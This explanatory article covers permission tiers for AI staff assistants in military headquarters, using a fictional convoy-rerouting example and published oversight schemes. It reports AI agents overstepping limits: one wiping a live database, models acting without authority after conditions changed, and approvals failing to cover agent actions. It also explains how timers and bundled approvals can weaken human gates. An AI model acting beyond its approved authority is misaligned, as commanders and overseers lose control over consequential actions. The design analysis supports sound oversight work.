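# Permission tiers for AI staff assistants in military headquarters: read, draft, stage, send

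## What a tool-using staff assistant is, and why its permissions are graded

A military staff helps a commander plan and control operations. The commander of an army division, a formation of very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, cannot follow every convoy, fuel delivery and intelligence report, so the staff divides the work among sections. In the US Army's numbering, G1 handles personnel, G2 intelligence, G3 operations and G4 logistics. These sections collect information, propose courses of action, turn the commander's decision into orders and check whether events still fit the plan. Nearly all of that work passes through documents, databases and messages, so it is an obvious candidate for AI systems built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

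A staff assistant is an AI system that does staff work in a headquarters and can call software tools. It can answer questions, as a chatbot does, but it can also search a database, edit a table or transmit a message. Mistakes in some of these actions do much more harm than mistakes in others, so some designs give the assistant a permission tier that limits what it may do without further human action. From lowest to highest, the tiers are read, draft, stage (prepare an item for a human to approve) and send.

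### The systems a staff writes to

Planning systems hold orders and the schedules that depend on them. An operation order sets out the situation, the mission and how the headquarters will supply and control its units. When something changes, the staff usually issues a fragmentary order, which contains only the changes, instead of rewriting the whole order. A movement table lists which vehicles use which road at what time. The crew of a fuel point and the military police at a crossroads both plan from the table, so a wrong entry affects people well beyond the convoy it describes.

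Tasking systems carry requests for assets that somebody else controls, such as a drone flight, a radar or a truck company. There are usually more requests than assets. A mistaken request wastes an asset even when nobody notices the mistake, because a drone sent to watch an empty road is unavailable for other requests.

Messaging systems include email, chat rooms and formal message traffic. A message takes seconds to send and is hard to take back, because a brigade may have moved by the time a correction arrives ten minutes later. A message from a division headquarters also carries the commander's authority, so a tired officer who receives it has little reason to ask whether a person or an AI wrote it.

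In a fictional example, a division headquarters learns at 0200 that a bridge is down, and one of its supply convoys is due to cross it before dawn. The headquarters' assistant could use all of these systems to respond. It could look up the convoy's route, write a short order to reroute it, change the movement table, request a drone to check the new route and message the brigade waiting for the supplies.

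All of this is ordinary staff work, and a duty officer would want most of it done quickly. If the report named the wrong bridge, the lookup does no harm, and the draft order sits in a private workspace until somebody deletes it. But the change to the movement table puts the convoy on a road that another unit expects to use alone, and the drone request pulls an aircraft off another job. The message may lead the brigade to send its own trucks to the wrong meeting point in the dark.

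### How a language model comes to act

A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers turn it into an assistant that can act by wrapping it in an ordinary program, often called scaffolding. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a War on the Rocks commentary on military uses of AI, lists the scaffolding's parts as tools, memory and planning loops, and calls the whole assembly an agent.

The loop starts when the program gives the model a text containing the user's request, any standing instructions, and a description of each available tool and the inputs it needs. The model produces either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a short, structured text that names one tool and fills in its inputs, for example a route lookup with the convoy's number. The program reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and may make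 another call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches its step limit.

In the bridge example, the first call might return a route that crosses the river at the broken bridge. With that result in the text, the assistant might next call a route-planning program for alternatives, then check the weight limit of each one. Because nobody wrote this sequence in advance, a headquarters cannot review the steps beforehand as it could with a fixed script, but it can decide beforehand which tools are on the list.

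The model also never accesses the movement table directly. The surrounding program does that, using whatever account and access rights the headquarters has given it. When the model requests a call, the program can run it, refuse it or hold it until a human has looked at it, and a permission tier is a rule for which of these the program does.

Without permission limits, an agent can destroy live data. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, pointed to a civilian firm whose agent wiped a live production database. The same article's two examples of agents' work are a scheduled search, which reads information, and an email campaign, which sends messages. Because the word "agent" covers both, the number of agents officials announce doesn't indicate how many can send.

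### What is in use in late 2026

Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), sorts AI systems more usefully into chatbots that advise human decision-makers, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute commands, and agents with the authority to act on their own. Most of the systems the US military has publicly described lack that authority. Thunderforge, for example, a planning project that Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft began building in 2025 for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe, is meant to draft plans and orders and test courses of action in simulated wargames.

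The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War) offers commercial AI models to its workforce. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models were added on August 31, 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Cameron Stanley, who heads the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the platform, told Congress in May that it had over 1.2 million users (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). By July it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to Edwards in *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

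In September, Graham (2026) reported a senior official's claim of a still larger number in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* put the total of unique users over the platform's first nine months at just over 1.7 million, which seems inconsistent with that claim. Either use jumped once ChatGPT arrived, or the two figures measure different things.

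The agent counts are harder to reconcile. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that Jacob Glassman, a research official, said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents within two weeks. Three weeks later Stanley testified that over 60,000 agents had been deployed. The CDAO has since written of "hundreds of thousands" within the platform's first six months. Perhaps one official counted every agent built and another only those in regular use. The totals are almost useless for judging permissions, because an agent on GenAI.mil may be little more than a saved set of instructions for writing a certain type of document.

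The people who promote the platform describe uses that amount to reading and drafting. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, an account of a training session, presents the agents as narrow assistants that users can build in plain English, without code. Google Cloud, which supplies the tool for building them, gives the examples of drafting papers to read before a meeting and dividing a large goal into a checklist. The department's own suggestions for ChatGPT include reconciling supply updates and drafting transportation requirements. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), officials speak of bringing AI models to existing data so that users can find things in it.

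Reports from actual headquarters are few, and they fit the same pattern. In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, the division's chief logistics officer, Lt. Col. Crystal Hines, says her section uses AI for first drafts of operation orders, which she estimates saves about five days of preparation. Her estimate concerns deliberate planning, where a staff has days to work with. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, describes something closer to the 0200 case. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, his team built an agent for spot reports, the brief notices that tell a headquarters about an event, and cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Its users were a White House task force for the football World Cup, which included people from the FBI and the Coast Guard as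 well as the military, so the comparison with a division staff is only approximate. MeriTalk also does not specify whether a person or the agent sends the finished report.

ChatGPT and Grok are also cleared only for sensitive but unclassified information on GenAI.mil, while a division in wartime normally keeps its orders on classified networks. Stanley said in mid-2026 that the department was looking at higher classification levels for the platform. Until those are in place, an assistant built there can't reach many of the planning systems in the bridge example.

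The Department of War announced Agent Network on June 25, 2026, as one of seven priority projects under its AI strategy, with the software companies Palantir and Lumbra as named contractors. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds." The agents so described have standing access to live systems and don't need a user to ask them a question first. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes the strategy as extending the project beyond targeting, to battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution."

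### What officials say the human decides

The public statements agree that the commander stays in charge. According to the Agent Network release, the system does not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders control every decision. DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026* (2026), an Army account of a new command system now with two infantry divisions, describes the technology as enhancing a leader's decisions without replacing them. Army Cyber Command goes further and keeps a human in the loop for all of its agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

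The promise about targets is fairly clear, but the promise about "every decision" is much less clear for staff work. In most headquarters, an officer on the night shift, rather than the commander, would decide whether to add a line to a movement table, using authority the commander has delegated. Whether an assistant may make that change by itself depends on its write access, meaning permission to alter records or send things in systems that others rely on. The release does not specify whether the agents can write to the systems they scan, whose login they use or which actions wait for approval. It also does not explain whether, after a commander picks an option, the staff write the orders and requests by hand or the software issues them all at once.

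Some descriptions suggest that assistants may write to systems as well as read from them. MeriTalk reported that Agent Network would speed up tasks that now require manual coordination across systems and teams, which would be hard to do with read access alone. Stanley's testimony mentions "bi-directional data sharing" for certain logistics and personnel datasets, meaning that data flows both into and out of those systems. It also mentions a "process automation" project with US European Command. These descriptions show that some of the connections a language model would need to change a military record exist or are being built, but not that a model can make such changes without a human's approval. An intelligence security official, speaking to Washington Technology about the department's agents in general, said that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge and held out little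 hope of governing them all.

### Ten levels of automation

Grading a machine's freedom to act is a much older idea than language models. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater machines. An operator on a ship could not steer such a machine moment by moment, because sound signals travel slowly through water and carry little data, so the computer had to do part of the job. The levels describe how much of the job the computer does.

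| Level | Division of work between human and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the job over for execution |
| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the human need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not carry it out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
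| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all |

For a staff assistant, the important division is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only with consent, while at level 6 it acts unless someone objects, an arrangement that researchers on cockpit automation later called management by exception. The officer sees the same proposal on the same screen at both levels, so they may look alike until the officer does nothing. If the duty officer in the bridge example is on the telephone for ten minutes, a level 5 assistant holds the new order, and the convoy drives on toward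 a bridge that is no longer there. A level 6 assistant sends the order and the convoy turns, whether or not anyone has checked that the new road can bear the weight of the trucks.

Requiring consent is not always the safer choice, because for some actions a delay is worse than an unchecked step. A headquarters might let a drone request go ahead unless someone objects, since the request is fairly easy to cancel. It would have more reason to require consent for an order that moves soldiers.

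Military writers usually make the same distinction between a human "in the loop," who approves each action, and a human "on the loop," who watches and can intervene. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, argue for a shift from the first to the second. They write for Scale AI, which sells such systems. In one of their proposals, software responds to an anomaly from a crude sensor by instantly tasking a better sensor to investigate. In the terms used above, the software writes to a tasking system without a human approving the individual request. MeriTalk describes the people around Agent Network as having "supervisory roles," which would fit level 5, 6 or 7, so it is worth asking which level applies.

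Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe a single task, but a staff assistant may make half a dozen different tool calls in a minute, so it makes more sense to set a level for each kind of action than for the assistant as a whole. Researchers have also found that the models' competence is uneven, which supports this approach. The War on the Rocks commentary cites tests by the nonprofit METR in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Those were civilian tests, but they suggest that an assistant's good record with draft orders is weak evidence of how well it will handle movement tables.

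Models also differ from one another. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, against 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. These figures should not be relied on heavily, because the simulations tested targeting rather than headquarters staff work, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. The difference between models is still relevant because GenAI.mil now offers its users a choice of several. A limit built into the surrounding program stays the same whichever model a user picks.

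## The four tiers and the cases that blur them

The four tiers differ in how far an item could travel, and what would change, if no human did anything more. An item is anything the assistant produces, such as an answer, an order, a table entry, a request or a message.

At the read tier, the assistant may look things up and answer questions, but it changes nothing that others rely on, and its answer goes only to the person who asked. At the draft tier, it may also write text or plans in a private workspace from which nothing takes effect. At the stage tier, it may place a finished item in a live system, with the addressees and format already set, so that the item needs only one human approval to take effect. At the send tier, it may put an item into effect without human approval of that item.

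The table shows the bridge example at each tier. Its last row applies the test to a case where the duty officer leaves the desk at 0210 and nobody takes over.

| Step | Read | Draft | Stage | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the convoy's route | Shows that the route crosses the broken bridge | Same | Same | Same |
| Order the convoy onto a new route | Lists roads that avoid the bridge | Writes the order in a private workspace | Places the order in the planning system, where one approval issues it | Issues the order |
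| Change the movement table | Shows which units have booked the new road | Edits a private copy of the table | Enters the change as pending, where one approval makes it live | Changes the live table |
| Request a drone | Shows which drones are free | Fills in a request form in the workspace | Places the form in the tasking system, where one approval submits it | Submits the request |
| Message the waiting brigade | Finds the last message the brigade received | Writes a new message | Places the message in the outbox, where one approval transmits it | Transmits the message |
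| Nobody does anything more | The convoy drives toward the bridge | The convoy drives toward the bridge | The convoy drives toward the bridge, and four items wait | The convoy turns, a drone changes jobs and the brigade acts on the message |

An assistant limited to reading, drafting or staging cannot send a new order, so the convoy stays on its old route. The commander would want this only if the report named the wrong bridge.

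The tier depends on what a system does with the item, whatever the label on the button. For example, clicking "Save" counts as drafting in a private document but as sending in a movement table that every unit reads live.

### Where reading stops being harmless

Designers place the fewest limits on reading. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a civilian platform on which AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs. The agents read logs and documentation without asking anyone, so diagnosing a failed job is quick.

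An enemy would have little interest in a scientist's job logs but would want a division's records. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, who runs public-sector sales for Broadcom's security business. An organization properly protects its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information, and lets an AI system read all of them. When someone asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, the system combines the records into a list of weak units that no single document contained.

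Lee's employer sells security products, so he has a commercial reason to raise the worry, but the problem is old. US classification rules have long allowed officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts. An assistant can now produce such a compilation in seconds, for a user who may not realize that the question was sensitive.

By the test, the list of weak units has traveled only to the officer who asked for it, but it now exists, perhaps in a chat log that other people can open. A read-tier assistant therefore needs a limit on which records it may combine, and its answer may need tighter protection than anything it read. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) rank reading lowest of twelve classes of action in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft framework for banks. Their ranking leaves out data theft, but they rate the sensitivity of the data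 separately and accept that it can make a read-only system much riskier.

Some searches also send information out of the headquarters. If the assistant checks a road's weight limit on a commercial website, the site's owner may learn which road was looked up. The assistant has changed no record, but the search counts as sending under the test because a detail of the division's plans has left the headquarters.

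Developers usually separate reading from other actions with a label on each tool. In *Agentao* (2026), a program for running AI agents, each tool is marked as read-only or not, and the read-only mode refuses any tool that isn't. This works as long as the developer has labeled the tools correctly. In a mail system that returns read receipts, for instance, a tool that opens a message also tells the sender it was opened, so it does more than read.

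### Drafts that people act on early

Suppose the assistant saves its draft order to reroute the convoy in a folder that the operations and logistics sections share. A logistics sergeant opens it at 0215 and has the fuel point moved to the new road. Nobody has approved the order, and the duty officer may still pick a different road. The assistant has only written a draft, but the draft has reached everyone with access to the folder.

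Staffs are prone to this mistake because they train to start early. A Navy training manual hosted by Navy Advancement describes a warning order as preliminary notice of an operation that a headquarters issues to give its units time to plan and prepare. The sergeant has treated the draft as a warning order, which an officer decides to issue, even though nobody made that decision about the draft.

Writing DRAFT across the top of the page may help a little, but keeping the file where only its user can open it helps more. The agents in *PegasusAI Studio* edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. A file outside the project folders might hold the agent's settings, and an unnoticed edit to it could change the agent's permissions.

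Other software can pick up a draft too. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it, which none of them could do alone. If a draft-tier assistant saves its work where a send-tier assistant collects it, the draft goes out with no human in between. A headquarters that checks each assistant's tier separately would miss this.

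A draft can influence later work even when nobody acts on it. In an Army staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal, the staff fed the AI's summaries back to it as reference material. By the third day, the AI was predicting an enemy order of march and likely objectives for five days ahead. The article treats this as the most significant discovery of the exercise, and the predictions may well have helped the planners. But a mistake in a first-day summary could have carried into every later product. The staff also had more to check, because summaries that had rarely run past three pages now averaged 20. One precaution would be to keep unapproved drafts out of the assistant's reference material. *Agentao*'s planning mode partly does this by blocking the agent from writing to its own memory as well as to files.

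### An AI-drafted order at Fort Polk

The most detailed account of drafting in a military headquarters comes from a training exercise. In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division went to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Army brigades fight mock battles against a skilled opposing force. Three captains on the brigade's staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, wrote about using AI there for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point.

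The humans supplied the plan. The lead plans officer worked out the concept at a map with the brigade commander and the operations officer, without asking the AI for options. In the twelfth hour of planning, he talked through a complex defense for 20 minutes, covering terrain, routes, objectives, the positions of supporting weapons and what to do if events went differently. The intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool captured what they said, and an AI tool trained on the structure of Army orders worked from the transcript. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a correctly formatted first draft of the brigade's operation order.

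During the exercise the brigade produced three complete operation orders, each in about 23 hours. That met the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to subordinate units. The spoken walkthrough and the first draft took only 50 minutes of the 23 hours. The staff also used AI to pull tasks and deadlines from the division's order, keep timelines consistent as the plan changed, and generate awkward questions about the plan's weak points.

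The heads of the staff sections checked the output and caught serious errors. The AI gave units the wrong designations and inverted phase lines, the map lines that troops use to coordinate their movement. It invented names for control measures that sounded plausible but did not appear in the original order. Some of its travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warn that any one of these mistakes, in a published order, could have led troops to fire on their own side or miss a linkup.

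This was drafting by the test, because no battalion would have received an order if everyone had left the command post when the draft appeared. The captains also list the tasks the brigade kept from the AI altogether: setting the commander's intent, choosing the decisive operation, authorizing fires, accepting risk and signing orders.

Col. Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, gave reporters a similar account in June, which Wright's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (2026) reproduces in full. Bell said that a brigade's order for the defense usually comes out at about the time the enemy's scouts arrive, but his was ready 72 hours ahead. He also said the brigade could issue a warning order in under half an hour, while the captains said it took up to an hour. The captains may have been timing a more complete document.

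Bell and the captains agree that AI should not develop courses of action, but for different reasons. Bell says that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). The captains argue that doctrine rightly gives this work to people because it depends on tactical imagination and on the commander's sense of acceptable risk. Their objection would stand even if a better model overcame Bell's.

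The brigade also used the read tier heavily. Drones and their sensors produced over 25,000 spot reports in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds, and Bell said that AI processed all of them. People probably could not have checked that output as closely as the section heads checked the orders.

Both accounts come from people who ran the experiment and were pleased with it. The captains say they worked faster than most brigades, but they give no figures for other brigades. They also do not say how many errors the section heads caught, and any error that everybody missed would not appear in their account. The network was unclassified and reliably connected, and the captains warn that the same tools may not be usable in combat.

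### Staging, timers and bundles

Staging closely resembles the way militaries already send formal messages. Isode, a company that sells military messaging software, describes a routine called "draft and release," which follows an allied communications manual. A drafter fills in the message form, and a releasing officer of appropriate seniority signs it. According to Navy Advancement's *Preparing The Message*, the releaser validates the contents and decides whether the message should go out. The releaser is usually the commanding officer, who may delegate the job. Semper Admin's *Naval Correspondence Messages* includes another check, in which the unit's security manager classifies the content before release.

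A stage-tier assistant takes the drafter's place in this routine, and the releaser's signature becomes the approval gate, the point where an action waits for a human to accept or reject it. This makes the releaser's job harder, because a human drafter can explain where a grid reference came from, will take some of the blame if it is wrong, and writes slowly enough for the releaser to keep up.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns developers that approval steps without a timeout or fallback can leave agents stalled indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. An order that sits in a queue from 0215 doesn't help the convoy, and approving it at 0500 may do damage because the convoy and the other traffic have moved.

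A staged item should therefore have a timer, but the tier depends on what happens when the timer runs out. If the system cancels the item or passes it to another officer, the item still can't go out without human approval. If the system releases the item, the assistant is working at the send tier with a delay, which matches Sheridan and Verplank's level 6. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of slides for a programming course, rules this out by requiring that an unavailable operator never count as permission. The slides also put a time limit on the approval. In their example, an approval covers one exact action, works once and expires after 15 minutes.

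Bundling changes can also blur the line between staging and sending. Suppose losing the bridge affects forty lines of the movement table, and the assistant puts all forty changes behind one button. If the officer can read the forty lines, and those exact lines then take effect, the assistant is staging. If the button reads "reroute affected convoys" and the assistant chooses the changes afterward, the officer has given a standing approval, which is consent given once for a whole class of later actions. The assistant is then sending, because nobody has looked at the forty changes before they take effect.

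Civilian products use both arrangements. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 of them stop to ask for approval while they work. Most of the 15 ask about a single command or tool call. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a whole plan, and several products have an "always allow" option that covers every later action of the same kind.

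A good bundle also lets the officer reject one line and keep the other 39. In an exercise from the UT Austin course, one score changes after a program has been approved to publish grades for 120 students, and people taking the course must decide what needs approving again. The course ties each approval to a digest, a short code computed from the content, so any change to the content produces a different code and voids the approval. Giving each line of the movement table its own code would let the other 39 changes go ahead when one is corrected, whereas a single code for the whole bundle would stop all forty.

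### What makes an approval real

Staging differs from sending only if the approver makes a real decision. The approver has to see the item that will take effect, have the time and information to judge it, and be able to refuse it without penalty. If any of these conditions is missing, an assistant assigned to the stage tier is effectively operating at the send tier.

Software can put into effect something other than the item shown on the screen. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studied 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three AI agent products. In 12 of them, the user's approval did not cover what the agent went on to do, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for instance because somebody had rewritten the approved script. These cases show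 that released products have had this fault, but not how common it is.

A check can also fail when each part of it seems to succeed. Santos-Grueiro gives an example with a service ticket, which works equally well with a movement table:

- An officer approves a change to version 7 of the table.
- Another section updates the table to version 8.
- A colleague approves the change for version 8 and then withdraws that approval.

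The program has to find one approval that is still in force and also names the current version. If it checks for each condition separately, both checks will pass, because the officer's approval is still in force and the colleague's withdrawn approval names version 8. But no approval in force covers the change to version 8.

The facts behind an approval may also change while the item waits. The order to reroute the convoy might depend on the new road being free from 0300 to 0500. If another unit books the road at 0225, the system should cancel the approval and prepare a new order. Telling the assistant to watch for such changes is not enough. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models a written rule about when they had authority to act, then changed the facts without telling them. All five mostly went ahead without authority, even when they could have looked up the change.

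The officer also needs enough information to judge the item. Wang and colleagues found that some products show little more than the question "Allow this action?" Others show the raw command, which a programmer can often judge but most people can't. A few show the old and new versions of a file together. For the movement table, a duty officer would want to see the old and new lines together, the source of the bridge report, the weight limit of the new road and the names of the other units using it.

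Reading all that takes time. The section heads at Fort Polk checked their drafts within a 23-hour planning cycle, while an officer whose convoy is an hour from the river has minutes. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when a person must answer many requests, makes careful reading even less likely.

Hsu and colleagues would judge the quality of approvals from the system's records. They count a system as one where humans approve every important action only if reviewers spend time on the proposals, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If the records show reflexive acceptance, they would classify the system at the next level of autonomy, whatever its settings. This principle is sensible, but an officer who never rejects anything may be careless or may have an assistant that is good at routine requests.

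Refusing should be as easy as accepting. A refusal in wartime may always take some time, but the software and the command shouldn't make it harder. If the officer who refuses an order has to write a new one from scratch at 0220, or explain to a superior why the night shift rejects so much, doubtful items will get through. It helps if the officer can correct an item before approving it, for example by fixing one wrong time in an otherwise good order. Wang and colleagues note that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the approver edit an action as well as accept or reject it, while ChatGPT's Actions feature only lets the approver accept or reject.

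### Who receives it, and whether it can be undone

A message to the logistics section down the hall and a message to a brigade thirty kilometers away are both sends, but a mistake in the message to logistics is easier to correct. Somebody in logistics can walk over and ask about it, while the brigade will probably act on its message at once. Hsu and colleagues make a similar distinction for banks, rating a note in an internal record as reversible and a message to a customer as hard to reverse.

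Whether a message stays inside the headquarters is only a rough guide to its tier, however. A chat room inside the division may include liaison officers from other units, who pass on what they read. A message to the drone operators in the next tent can lead them to launch an aircraft. A more useful test is whether the recipient will act before anyone can notice a mistake.

Many email systems let a sender recall a message, but that doesn't undo what people have already done in response. If the brigade has already sent its trucks to the wrong meeting point, they still have to drive back. The staff can cancel the drone request with little waste before takeoff, but canceling it later saves only the rest of the flight. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends partly on how quickly somebody spots the error.

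In the banking framework from Hsu and colleagues, a trade that the bank can cancel within a set period is partially reversible, and a payment that has gone out is irreversible. A headquarters could create its own cancellation period by holding each outgoing message for two minutes. That would help only if somebody was watching the queue, and the assistant would still be at the send tier, because each message would go out unless somebody cancelled it.

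### Whether four tiers are enough

The four tiers describe how much a human must still do before an item takes effect, not how bad a mistake would be. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous system that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Similarly, a send-tier assistant that posts the dining hall's opening hours is less dangerous than a stage-tier assistant that prepares orders to move soldiers.

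Some civilian designers therefore base the amount of human control on an action's consequences. AWS advises developers to let agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, have them notify an operator of medium-risk ones, and require approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. The UT Austin slides call for approval of an email's exact content before it goes out. For destructive actions such as deleting data, they call for two people or an emergency procedure with extra logging. A draft protocol circulated through the IETF, an internet standards body, has the strictest rule, which bars agents from taking any irreversible action autonomously.

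A headquarters would struggle to apply that rule literally. Almost any message becomes irreversible once a unit has acted on it, so the rule would keep nearly everything that leaves the headquarters out of the send tier. Waiting can also be irreversible, for example when a convoy reaches the river before anyone approves its new route.

Still, the tiers need a second axis, because the right tier for an action depends on whom it reaches and whether the staff can undo it. Keeping that axis simple is difficult. Hsu and colleagues combine five levels of autonomy with twelve classes of action, for sixty combinations, and add a catalogue of 55 controls. A bank with a compliance department might manage that, but an officer on the night shift could not remember it all.

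The staff of a headquarters might need to answer only two questions, once for each tool, when it sets up the assistant. Will anyone outside the headquarters act on the result, and can the staff undo it before that happens? In the bridge example, the assistant could then record the bridge report in the duty log by itself, because a mistake there is easy to correct. The order, the change to the movement table and the message to the brigade would stay at the stage tier. The commander would have to decide about the drone request, which goes outside the headquarters but is easy to cancel until the aircraft takes off.

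## Published schemes and what each one grades

Several groups have published permission schemes for AI systems, two for armed forces and the others mostly for civilian software. The schemes all range from a passive tool at the lowest level to an independent one at the highest, but their levels measure different things, so the same assistant can rank near the top of one scheme and near the bottom of another.

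### Writing battle plans without executing them

In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an independent American research group, proposed that the US military use generative AI to summarize intelligence and draft operations orders. Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT* reported that SCSP's analysts thought AI should write battle plans but not execute them. Justin Lynch, who headed SCSP's defense studies, said an AI could conceivably send its orders directly to a swarm of combat drones, but called this a terrible idea. He worried about a system that tries to help but misunderstands, and gave the example of the knights who killed Thomas Becket in 1170 after King Henry II complained about him.

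SCSP sorted the uses into three classes:

- Content generation is the work chatbots already do, adapted to tasks such as summarizing secret intelligence reports or supply inventories.
- Automated orchestration lets the AI find and query the right databases and tools. Lynch said an operations center usually has access to hundreds of them, and its staff have time to learn far fewer.
- Agentic AI carries out some tasks under strict controls, such as telling other AI programs to gather missing information or organizing supply convoys.

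SCSP's classes run from uses that are possible soon to uses that need years of preparation, so they rank uses by technical ambition. Reading ranks above drafting because connecting an AI to hundreds of databases is harder than having it summarize one report. A headquarters that treated the classes as permission levels would trust a search assistant more than one that writes orders.

The agentic class suggests that SCSP used "execute" narrowly, to mean combat, since organizing a supply convoy requires sending messages. Lynch also said the whole proposal stayed within Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A movement table isn't a weapon, so the directive does little to settle who may change one. According to War on the Rocks, a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive so that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command."

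### Brazil's four levels of employment

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri et al., September 2026) is a more detailed military proposal, written by six researchers at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica. It describes an assistant for all three of Brazil's armed services. A coordinating program splits each request among specialized agents, each with its own short list of data and tools. Permissions depend on the type of work, termed the "level of employment".

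| Employment | What the assistant may read | What it may do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, financial and maintenance data | Combine data and write reports and analyses | Any action that directly affects operational systems |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level planning data | Write analyses and scenarios | All decisions, which belong to general officers and the Ministry of Defense |
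| Operational | Command-and-control data for a theater of operations | Correlate information and propose courses of action | Approval of the proposals, by the operational commander |
| Tactical | Possibly live sensor data from one unit or platform | Give immediate alerts and suggestions | Direct control of any action that affects a weapon system |

Throughout the design, a human must approve any recommendation that could affect an operational or weapon system before it takes effect, and the assistant never carries out an attack by itself. The paper doesn't list every point at which approval is mandatory, but it recommends that designers define those points for each level and each use.

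The four levels differ more in what the assistant may see than in what it may do. It reads and drafts at every level. The proposal leaves open whether the assistant also stages changes, which depends on what happens after the commander approves one. If software then enters the new route in the movement table, the assistant has staged the change, but if a sergeant types it in, the assistant has only drafted it.

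Tactical alerts fit the tiers worst. Braga and colleagues treat an alert as a tightly limited form of autonomy, but a driver who receives one may brake or turn before any officer has looked at it. If the tier depends on what would change if no human did anything more, an alert that goes straight to a unit belongs in the send tier.

A headquarters would also have to decide which level each job belongs to. Logistics data appears under administrative employment as an example of non-sensitive data, but the route of a supply convoy near the front is a tactical matter.

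Nobody has built or tested the Brazilian design. Braga and colleagues call it conceptual and propose to test a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise. They would measure how much faster options reach the decision-maker, how well the options match those of experts, how many come with a complete chain of evidence, and how well the system resists attack. They would also record how often people override the assistant and how long approvals take. The approval times would show how much of the time saved in drafting is lost waiting for approval.

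### How much the user has to do

Civilian researchers have worked on the same problem without the military categories. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by how little they involve the user, and name each of their five levels after the user's role:

1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over at any time.
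3. A consultant gives advice and asks for changes while the agent does most of the work.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent.
5. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency stop, but has no other control.

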